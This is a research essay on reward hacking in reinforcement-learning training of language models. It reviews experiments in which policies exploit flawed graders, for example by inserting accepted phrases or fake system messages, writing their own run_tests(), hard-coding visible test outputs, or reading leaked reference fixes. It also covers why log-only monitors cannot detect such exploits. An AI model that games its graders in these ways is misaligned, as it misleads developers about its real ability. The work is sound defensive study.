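Exploitation started in 12 of the 33 main runs with planted patterns. The pattern that the policy exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six and the highest starting frequency in only two. Planting the patterns made this a controlled test, but it replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Six other runs planted only two patterns each, at a combined 3% to 3.8%, and the pattern with the higher exposure was again exploited first every time.

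Exploitation began at a step roughly equal to 280 divided by the exposure, the number of rewards a pattern earned per step at the start. A pattern that earned four rewards a step was therefore exploited from around step 70, and one that earned two from around step 140. Each pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by then. In the six runs with two patterns, exploitation began earlier, at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step, probably because the policy was already writing the winning pattern more often as training went on.

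The team used a fixed pool of 2,229 problems and 32 problems per step, so one epoch took about 70 steps. In the six runs with two patterns, exploitation began between steps 40 and 60. If the program worked through a shuffled pool, the policy had not seen any problem twice by then, and I infer that a pool of 100,000 similar problems would probably have produced the same timing.

The two experiments give different estimates of how much rarity delays an exploit. By Lyu and colleagues' formula, an exploit that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as long. By Prime Intellect's estimate for words with starting frequencies above 1%, it takes only 10 to 17 more steps. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because Prime Intellect used a learning rate 100 times higher and measured the time until the exploit reached half of all responses, not until it rose by five points. Both estimates could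 also be right in their own range. Once exploits appear in every batch, their frequency grows exponentially, so a lower starting frequency adds little time. When they appear only every few steps, most of the delay comes from waiting for them to appear. Prime Intellect gives a similar explanation for its rarest words.

### When a rare exploit never arrives

The claim that rarity only delays an exploit depends on the run being long enough for the exploit to start. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, an unplanted policy wrote five of the patterns in 76,800 rollouts and never exploited the judge. Even if a judge accepted every pattern that the policy writes naturally, the policy would earn fewer than 0.03 rewards per step from them. Extrapolating the timing formula to that rate, far beyond its data, gives a start after more than 10,000 steps, but the run lasted 300.

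Some exploits might not emerge even in a very long run, because a response becomes more likely only when its expected reward is above the group's average. In one run, the judge accepted fake system messages 30% of the time and the starting policy's ordinary answers 26% of the time. The fake messages had almost no advantage and never became common, although they had the highest exposure among the available patterns.

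A faster exploit can also crowd out a slower one. Once one pattern fills most responses, the policy stops sampling the others. Ten patterns on hard problems had enough exposure to start but didn't, and in nine of those cases a pattern with higher exposure took over in the same run. But in three of four runs with one design, the rarer pattern replaced the one that took over first by the end of training, because the judge accepted it more reliably. The rarer pattern passed the five-point mark 10, 20 and 130 steps after the other one did.

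An exploit also gains less advantage when honest solutions are often accepted. Lyu and colleagues trained on hard problems, which the starting policy solved about 17% of the time, and on easy ones, which it solved about 76% of the time. No exploit started on the easy problems, even at exposures of up to 9.4. Judges with exploitable flaws accepted about a fifth of the early responses on hard problems and about two thirds on easy ones, so an accepted exploit got an advantage about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems.

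Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found an effect in the same direction in a coding environment. Easier training problems slowed reward hacking and reduced its final level. They extended the runs from 400 to 800 steps to check whether the easier problems had only delayed the hacking, and the hacking rates barely changed.

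This seems to conflict with Prime Intellect's result that an exploit spreads faster when the policy has already mastered the visible task. The difference probably comes from how the exploit is rewarded. Prime Intellect added the reward for "silver" to the reward for the constraints, so a policy that met every constraint could still gain by adding the word. With a pass/fail judge, a policy that solves the problem already has the full reward and gains nothing from the exploit. Most grader errors in RLVR involve pass/fail rewards, so easy tasks should usually protect against them.

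### The same problems, a different onset

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, used 325 runs on about 1,000 LeetCode problems to test whether an exploit's starting rate determines its *onset*, the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. In most of the runs, the prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the solution but doesn't show the function. A policy can earn full reward with a wrong solution on any of the problems by writing its own run_tests().

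Some policies that hacked more often before training took substantially longer to reach the 50% mark than policies that started lower. The time to reach that mark also varied between runs with identical settings, and the median of five runs differed from the median of five others by 24% on average. Prime Intellect ran each word only once, so its results would not have shown this variation.

The order of the problems strongly affected when hacking began. Deng and colleagues compared four ordinary orderings, including a random one and one that starts with the easy problems, with four designed to delay hacking. With the same pool, the designed orderings increased the average time to onset by 96.6%. Starting with the easy problems led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems come last, when correct solutions are too rare to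 compete with the hack.

With more rollouts per problem, the exploit also began after fewer steps, as the formula p·u·B·G predicts. But the number of problems per step stayed fixed, so going from 16 to 64 rollouts per problem quadrupled the total rollouts per step. The exploit may not have taken fewer rollouts to begin.

To choose the orderings, they built a simulator that tracks the probability of a correct solution, a hack or another outcome on each problem, and learns how a rewarded rollout on one problem changes those probabilities on the others. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and it predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model to within 11% on average. If hacking did not spread between problems, the simulator would have few such effects to learn.

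The most relevant result for pool size comes from a smaller set of runs in which a policy can see the example tests and pass by hard-coding their outputs. At first, most solutions that passed only the visible tests were ordinary wrong programs, and clear hard-coding was much rarer. By the end, hard-coding dominated, probably because it works on far more problems than any one bug does, as in the comparison between Khalifa and colleagues' results and Zhang's.

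The simulator also ranked problems by how strongly a rewarded hack on each one spreads to the others, and the policy produced shortcuts or hard-coded answers on all three of the highest-ranked problems. If a few problems start the spread, a shared exploit might appear earlier in a larger pool, which is more likely to contain one of those problems. This is speculation, since Deng and colleagues don't report results on pool size.

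### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to vary the number of tasks and measure when an exploit begins. In the closest, *Wrong the Same Way*, Li and colleagues compared 16 and 64 multiplication tasks, but they measured the hacked share at the end of training, not when the exploit began. Every step also used the whole pool, so each task got the same number of visits in both cases, whereas the argument for larger pools assumes that each task gets fewer. Zhang doubled the length of the run but kept the pool at 250 exercises, and the CoinRun experiments varied the number of levels but measured memorization.

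A direct test could train the same starting policy separately on nested random pools of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 mathematics problems, so that the difficulty is about the same in each. Each run would have 400 steps of 32 problems with eight rollouts per problem, or 102,400 rollouts in total. This gives 128, 12.8 and 1.28 epochs, respectively.

The experimenters would plant one of two exploits in an otherwise exact grader. In some runs, the grader would also accept one wrong answer per problem, chosen because the starting policy gives it in about 1% of its attempts. In the others, it would also accept any answer containing a particular phrase, which the starting policy uses in about 1% of its attempts. Every run would keep solved problems in the pool, since dropping them would change how often the others return. The experimenters would use the exact answers to tell when the exploit took hold,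 both in training and on held-out problems.

If the calculations above are roughly right, the shared phrase should take hold at about the same step in all three pools. Before any learning, the wrong answers tied to single problems should appear at least once on nearly all of the 100 problems, 64% of the 1,000 and 10% of the 10,000, so their hacked share should end up highest in the smallest pool. If that share were the same in all three pools, Zhang's flat trend would look like a general property of task-specific errors, and the short runs would no longer be its likely explanation.

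The test also needs to separate pool size from repetition. Training on the 10,000 problems for ten times as long would repeat each problem as often as in the 1,000-problem runs. If the hacked share then matched the share in those runs, the number of epochs would be the cause.

The onset varied so much between Deng and colleagues' runs that each setting would need about ten seeds, or 60 runs before counting the longer ones. Their runs with the 0.6-billion-parameter model took about 13 GPU-hours each, so the whole test would take about 800 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what they used. The data they plan to release also includes runs on subsets of the problems, which might already give a partial answer.

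## Replacing, retiring and repairing tasks during training

The calculations above assume that the task pool and its graders stay fixed for the whole run. Developers can instead add, replace or retire tasks or change the graders during training, and each kind of change affects different exploits.

If a developer replaces every task after each epoch but keeps the same grader, no problem appears twice. Memorized answers then earn no reward later, and a gap in one test suite can be exploited on only one visit. But a checker that passes any answer containing "Certainly" also does so on the new tasks, so the expected number of rewarded samples per step, p·u·B·G, stays the same. If the developer instead keeps the tasks and repairs the checker, adding "Certainly" no longer earns reward on any task, but memorized answers are still rewarded.

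*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit shared across tasks. The team trained small models to fix bugs in software repositories, and each task's container held leftover data that exposed the reference fix. In one run with a 9-billion-parameter model, the share of rollouts in which the model looked for this data rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. Most of the public task sets the team used have the same leftover data, so new tasks from those sources would have had the same exploit. Adding one clean-up step to container preparation removed it from every task.

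| Change to the run | Errors specific to one task | Errors shared by many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or replacing tasks | fewer repeat rewards for each error | no effect if the new tasks use the same grader |
| Retiring solved tasks | stops the reward, usually after the policy has learned the error | no direct effect, and possibly a harmful one |
| Generating tasks by program | no repeated tasks, so no stored answers | one checker scores every task from the generator |
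| Strengthening or rotating graders | removes the errors that the new tests catch | a repair to shared code works on every task |
| Auditing rewarded responses | finds errors as often as the policy makes them | the same |

### Tasks from a generator

A program that writes tasks comes close to the thought experiment, because it can supply a new problem each time training needs one. *Reasoning Gym* (2025) is a library of such generators, each with its own checker, and *SCALER* (2026) builds generators out of existing programming problems. *RLVE* (2025) reports the clearest gain. Training one model further on 400 generated environments raised its average score on reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points, while continuing its original training with more than three times the compute raised it by 0.49.

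This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh tasks, since the 400 environments also differ from the original training data in variety and difficulty. The benchmarks measure whether skill transfers to other problems, not whether the policy exploited any of the 400 checkers during training.

A generator uses one checker for an unlimited number of tasks. Suppose 400 generators each supply an equal part of the 512,000 rollouts in the earlier example. Each checker scores 1,280 rollouts, so a flaw in one checker can affect as many rollouts as a flaw in one task from a fixed pool of 400, however many different problems the generator writes. If the checkers share code for reading the final answer, a flaw in that code can affect all 512,000 rollouts. Egashira and colleagues' policies never saw the same decimal sum twice, but flawed checkers still ruined some of the policies.

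Developers can also regenerate the pool at intervals. FrogNano, a 4-billion-parameter coding agent, trained for five rounds of 200 updates, with new tasks for each round. According to Liu and colleagues, the FrogNano team mostly chose tasks that it expected the policy to solve about half the time. FrogNano scored 61.5% on SWE-bench Verified after a nominal 256,000 rollouts.

Liu and colleagues trained the same base model, Qwen3.5-4B, on an initial pool of 3,606 R2E-Gym tasks, removing some during training and adding none. Their best checkpoint scored 62.0% after 43,520 training rollouts. Their later audit found that about 28% of these tasks had tests that accept a wrong fix. The two runs differ in software, training algorithm and evaluation settings, and the comparison doesn't measure how often either policy exploited its tests. Still, the result shows that a 4-billion-parameter model can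 reach this score without new tasks being added.

### Retiring the tasks a policy has solved

In Liu and colleagues' main runs, the program removed a task for the rest of the run once all eight rollouts in a group solved it, and never checked it again. The R2E-Gym run also removed any task that the policy failed on all eight attempts on each of three consecutive visits.

Eviction is meant to save compute. Early in training on R2E-Gym, 51.6% of rollouts were in groups where all eight rollouts got the same score, and the policy learns nothing from such groups. In a nearly identical run with eviction, the share fell from 49.4% over the first 100 updates to 19.6% over updates 401 to 500.

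The rule uses the training reward, so it retires a task as "mastered" whether the policy has solved it or found a wrong patch that always passes. Retirement stops further reward for the exploit, but it tends to come late. A task with a pass rate of 80% has a 17% chance of retiring on each visit, compared with 66% for a task with a pass rate of 95%. In the earlier example of drift within one task, the hacked share had climbed from 75% to 92% by the time the pass rate reached 95%.

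Retiring tasks that always fail protects better against rare exploits, because the policy gets only 24 attempts at each one. An exploit that the policy writes 1% of the time would appear in those attempts on 21% of tasks, and one that it writes 0.1% of the time would appear on about 2%. This rule didn't measurably reduce accuracy either. The average score on SWE-bench Verified was 53.2% with both rules and 53.9% when only solved tasks were retired, a difference within the noise between runs.

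Retiring solved tasks may help a shared exploit spread. In Li and colleagues' approximation, training amplifies a wrong response when its effective share of accepting tasks, u_eff, exceeds the pass rate, and retiring solved tasks lowers the pass rate across those that remain. In Liu and colleagues' main run with the 4-billion-parameter model, the average reward on the remaining tasks fell from 0.437 at step 250 to 0.258 at step 450. An exploit with a u_eff of 0.35 would become less common at the first value and more common at the second. The approximation comes from a toy model, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect. Lyu and colleagues' experiment is consistent with that direction, since exploits spread on hard problems and never on easy ones.

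### Forgetting that the training reward can't show

The main run with Qwen3.5-4B used 7,500 training tasks. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified peaked at 64.2% at step 250, then fell by 8.6 points over the next 200 steps, while the reported training reward fell only from 0.636 to 0.614.

The training reward barely moved because of how Liu and colleagues calculate it. A plain average would fall as the easy tasks leave, even if the policy lost nothing. They therefore count every retired task as solved:

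adjusted reward = (m + (D − m) · r̄) / D

D is the original number of tasks, m is the number retired, and r̄ is the average reward on the rest. By step 450, 48% of the tasks had been retired. They accounted for 0.48 of the reported 0.614 without being run.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the policy could still solve these tasks by running 300 retired tasks from each of their three sources four times each, using the checkpoints from steps 350 and 500.

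| Retired tasks from | 4B at step 350 | 4B at step 500 | 9B at step 350 | 9B at step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 0.952 | 0.851 | 0.973 | 0.968 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 0.946 | 0.845 | 0.963 | 0.951 |
| Scale-SWE | 0.968 | 0.852 | 0.970 | 0.967 |

The scores at step 350 show that lucky groups weren't the reason the tasks were retired, because a policy that solves a task only 80 or 90% of the time would have scored about that on the rerun. Over the next 150 steps, the 4B model lost about ten points on tasks it was no longer training on.

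Part of this loss came from malformed or cut-off responses. The probe gave −1 to rollouts that ended in one, and on R2E-Gym these rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200. A rollout that drops from about 0.95 to −1 loses nearly two points of reward, so the 25 extra ones could explain about 0.04 of the 0.10 decline, and the rest looks like a loss of skill.

The 9B model trained on the same tasks with the same settings, and its score barely changed, although 41% of its pool had retired by step 350, compared with 44% for the 4B model. Its best score, 63.8%, came at step 600. Liu and colleagues also report 65.7% for a 9B model, but that run isn't comparable because it used 12,389 tasks and changed two other settings. They suspect that the smaller model lacks the capacity to keep old skills while it learns the hardest remaining tasks. Without a 4B run that kept its solved tasks, it isn't clear that retirement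 caused the 4B model's decline.

The probe takes little compute and would work in any run that retires tasks. Returning some retired tasks to training might also prevent the forgetting, but it would bring some exploits back into the pool.

### Repairing tests before training

Liu and colleagues also measured the effects of weak tests. They started from 17,861 coding tasks that had passed the standard check, in which the tests fail on the buggy code and pass on the reference fix. For each task, an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B wrote plausible but wrong patches, such as a fix that covers only the reported case, and correct patches that differed from the reference. The agent scored both kinds with the program that computes the training reward.

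On 5,351 tasks (30.0%) a wrong patch got full reward, and on another 3,143 (17.6%) the tests rejected a correct one. One weak test, for the image library Pillow, calls the function that inverts an image but discards the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed. These rates depend on the agent, which itself judged which patches were wrong, and a stronger attacker might have found more, as in Rajan's audit.

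The same model then tried to strengthen the 5,351 weak suites. It could see the reference fix, but its instructions allowed it to add only checks that follow from the issue or the library's established behaviour. Liu and colleagues accepted 4,909 of the strengthened suites and used 4,889 of them in a controlled comparison. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on these tasks with the original tests and another on the same tasks with the strengthened tests.

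The policy trained with the strengthened tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified at step 200. The policy trained with the original tests scored at most 55.5% at any checkpoint up to step 350, and it scored lower at every matching step. Each version had a single run, and Liu and colleagues put the spread between runs of one recipe at about 2 points, so the gap of at least 3.6 points is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

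The advantage appeared within a few epochs. Two hundred steps with 16 groups each make 3,200 task visits. If about half of all groups had uniform scores and were left out of the batch, as happened early in the R2E-Gym training, the actual number of visits was about 6,400, or 1.3 epochs.

Zhang's similar comparison on short Python exercises found a difference of only 0.20 points. The main reason is probably the choice of tasks. Fewer than a third of Zhang's exercises had leaky tests, while every task in this comparison had tests that accepted a known wrong patch. Zhang's models also gained little from training, which left little room for a difference.

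The result doesn't show that the policy trained with weak tests learned to exploit them, and Liu and colleagues say it doesn't identify which shortcuts the policy used. A policy that gets full reward for half-finished fixes may simply learn less about finishing them.

The original tests also made the training look better. By step 250, 40.9% of the tasks had retired under the original tests and 29.0% under the strengthened ones. *Arctic-SWE* treats this gap as an estimate of false mastery in its main text, but notes in its appendix that the two policies had learned from different rewards, so the gap doesn't come from rescoring the same patches. Retirement speed is a poor guide to task quality in any case. Liu and colleagues also compared training on 7,500 tasks that had passed their audit with training on 7,500 that mostly had not. The better tasks retired faster (35.3% compared with 23.8%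 by step 250) and led to higher scores on SWE-bench Verified.

### When the repair fails

A strengthened suite was accepted only if the reference fix passed it and the buggy code failed it. The weak suites had already met both conditions, so this check doesn't prove that the new tests reject the wrong patches the old ones let through. Liu and colleagues later added a stricter check, in which a shortcut must pass the old suite and fail the new one, but they have run it on only 20 tasks.

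In one of these tasks, for a tool that runs commands on code in documentation files, a shortcut hard-coded the two file extensions mentioned in the issue and ignored the user's settings. The strengthened suite included a test with a custom extension, which the shortcut failed. On 114 of the 4,909 tasks, however, the set of tests that determines the reward did not include the new tests, so the repair may have changed nothing.

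Repairs to shared code can also fail, and then they fail on every task. The clean-up step that closed the leak of reference fixes doesn't stop the run if it fails. In an earlier run, the clean-up was missing for 240 steps before a check on the finished containers revealed the problem.

Another repair concerned the program that reads the model's commands, which silently corrected many malformed ones, so a rollout could contain bad formatting and still earn reward. Liu and colleagues saw the effect in a stress test on only 160 tasks. When the grader checked only the corrected commands, reward levelled off at about 74.5% and then began to collapse in epoch 42, with formatting errors in the output. The collapse didn't happen when the grader also checked the raw text. After further fixes to the training system, reward averaged 95.8% over epochs 200 to 230.

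Repetition may not have caused this failure, even though it appeared so late. An epoch over 160 tasks took only five updates, so epoch 42 was about update 210. The grader's leniency applied to every task, so the timing of the failure should depend on the number of updates rather than the number of epochs. A run with a larger pool might have failed at the same update, in its first or second epoch.

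Developers who can't find the flaw in a grader could rotate among several graders. If one of two graders is chosen at random for each attempt and an exploit fools only one of them, the exploit earns reward half of the time. That was too little to sustain the "python" exploit on the decimal sums, where an honest policy could earn about 90%. On tasks that the policy solves honestly 20% of the time, the exploit would still earn more reward than honest attempts. Rotation also doesn't help against an exploit that fools both graders.

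### Testing the verifier with wrong answers

Someone has to know about a flaw before they can repair it. Fuzzing looks for flaws before training by generating many wrong answers and checking which the verifier accepts. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray built verifiers with deliberate, realistic bugs, paired each with a stricter version, and ran both on the same generated answers. The buggy versions accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls (requests to another program, in a fixed format) and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none of them.

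Adding the checks one at a time showed which ones reduced false positives. The buggy mathematics verifier accepted the first number it found anywhere in the response. Requiring a marked final answer cut its false-positive rate from 83% to 23%. A check for contradictory answers had no further effect, and a tighter numerical tolerance brought the rate to zero. For programs, the false-positive rate fell from 55% to 26% when the verifier stopped accepting printed text as a result, and to zero when it also ran hidden tests.

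Ray then replayed 100 mathematics answers, 60 of them wrong, through two verifiers based on existing open-source tools. The first, math-verify, accepted ten of the wrong answers. All ten contained the right number but had no marked final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends partly on how a correct answer is defined. The second, built on the algebra library SymPy, accepted none of the wrong answers.

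Both verifiers accepted all 40 correct answers, so the stricter SymPy verifier did not wrongly reject any on this set. Ray presents the stricter verifier as a trade-off because it accepted fewer answers overall (40, compared with 50) and could parse fewer of them (76, compared with 90). Measuring how often strictness leads to wrong rejections would take more correct answers in unusual formats, which strict checkers tend to reject.

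A third tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't read any of them, so its false-positive rate alone would make it look perfect.

Fuzzing needs no training run. When Ray drew answers at random from a fixed set of templates, two attempts found an exploit in 94 of 100 trials for mathematics and 98 of 100 for tool calls, but a language model doesn't draw from such a set. Most of the bugs were planted, Ray wrote both the bugs and the answers that trigger them, and no language model was trained on any of the verifiers tested. Fuzzing estimates how widely a grader accepts an error, which is the u in p·u·B·G. Estimating p requires samples from the policy that will be trained.

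### What the training record can't reveal

Fuzzing brings in answers whose correctness is already known. Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, a developer cannot detect exploits from the logs of the run alone, even though those logs contain every prompt, response, reward and gradient.

The proof compares two possible worlds with the same verifier. In one, every response that the verifier accepts is correct, and in the other, some of them are wrong. Suppose the same training program runs in both worlds with the same random choices. The first prompt is the same, so the policy writes the same response. The verifier gives the same reward, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the response is correct. The update is therefore the same, and so is every later step. The two runs leave identical logs, so a monitor that reads only the logs must raise the alarm in both worlds or in neither,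 and it's wrong in one of them.

Moya and colleagues extend the argument. Even a monitor that knows some accepted responses are wrong can't guarantee a correct label for any particular one, because for each there is a possible world in which the monitor is wrong at least half of the time. The logs would also be the same if the correct and incorrect responses swapped labels, so an update that removes errors in one world would remove correct responses in the other. No correction to the training is therefore guaranteed to reduce errors without also reducing correct responses.

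In the wind problem, the logs would show a policy converging on 12.8 and getting full reward, just as they would if 12.8 were right. A person could calculate the cube root, but that requires knowledge that isn't in the logs. The proof doesn't rule out monitors with knowledge of the task, and such a monitor could recognize that a table of hard-coded answers isn't a solution.

The theory assumes a fixed verifier and a fixed distribution of prompts, but the same reasoning applies to some ways of refreshing a pool. The eviction rule uses only rewards, so it would retire the same tasks in both worlds and can't favour correct solutions over exploits. Liu and colleagues' repairs avoid this limit because the agent that wrote them used the issue and the reference fix to decide what a correct patch must do.

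### Correcting the update with audits

An audit shows whether one accepted response is really correct. Training against the errors that audits find can make correct responses less likely too, because correct responses and errors share parameters. This happened at first in one of Moya and colleagues' toy experiments.

Their *projected audit correction* avoids this by removing the part of the correction that would change the pass rate. If g is the gradient of the verifier's reward and h is the gradient of the probability of the audited errors, the parameters move in the direction

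g − λ · (h − g · (g·h) / |g|²)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. The term in brackets is the part of h at right angles to g, so to a first approximation subtracting it leaves the pass rate growing at the same speed. The pass rate is the probability of a correct response plus the probability of an accepted error, assuming the verifier rejects no correct responses. Any probability that the correction takes from the errors must therefore go to correct responses.

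Moya and colleagues tested this on the digit-replacement task, where a small model trained with plain GRPO had learned to copy the hint and got 2.2% of answers correct. Auditing every accepted response raised accuracy to 97.2%. Auditing a random quarter of them gave 95.2%, although the theorem assumes that audits cover every error.

The experiment's setup favours the method. A program can check the digits exactly, so the audits made no mistakes. The only exploit worked on every task, so each audited case taught the policy something about all of them. Audits would help much less with task-specific errors, since auditing one wrong patch would teach the policy little about the next task's tests.

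Auditing also requires many labels. In the 512,000-rollout run from the earlier example, if half of the rollouts pass, auditing a quarter of the passes would take 64,000 labels. Fewer audits can still give an unbiased estimate of the update direction if every accepted response has a known chance of being selected, but the estimate is noisier, and a single update may move the model in the wrong direction.

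Using audits only to measure the problem takes much less work. A random sample of 300 rewarded responses would estimate a hacked share of 7% to within about 3 points. Repeating this at several checkpoints would show whether the share is growing. The errors found would also show which graders to repair. It would make sense to start with any mistake that appeared across many tasks, as in Li and colleagues' experiment with two repairs that removed equally many errors.

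### Repairing during a run

Liu and colleagues repaired their tests before training started, so their comparison doesn't show what happens when a grader changes halfway through. A late repair may do less than an early one. Once a policy passes a task almost entirely by giving a wrong answer that the grader accepts, nearly every rollout fails after the repair, and the policy learns nothing from a group in which all rollouts fail. In the drift example, the correct answer had a probability of 10% at the start, so a group of eight would contain at least one correct answer on 57% of visits. By the time the pass rate reached 99%, that probability had fallen to 4%, and only 28% of visits would include a correct answer.

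Adding tasks brings new errors into the run. At the rates that Liu and colleagues found, 1,000 new coding tasks that had passed only the standard check would include about 300 with tests that accept a wrong patch and about 180 with tests that reject a correct one. If a faulty test accepts a mistake that the policy already makes often, that mistake will earn reward on the first visit, so regularly adding unchecked tasks keeps rewarding errors. Filtering reduces the supply of tasks. Only 7,500 of the 21,099 tasks that Liu and colleagues started with passed both of their checks.

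Each change also makes the run harder to interpret. Retiring easy tasks or making tests stricter lowers the average reward, and adding easier tasks raises it, even if the policy stays the same. Adjusting for retired tasks hid the 4B model's decline. A fixed set of held-out tasks, scored at every checkpoint by a fixed grader not used in training, would give a more reliable record. When a training grader changes, scoring the same saved rollouts with the old and new versions would separate the effect of the new grader from any change in the policy.
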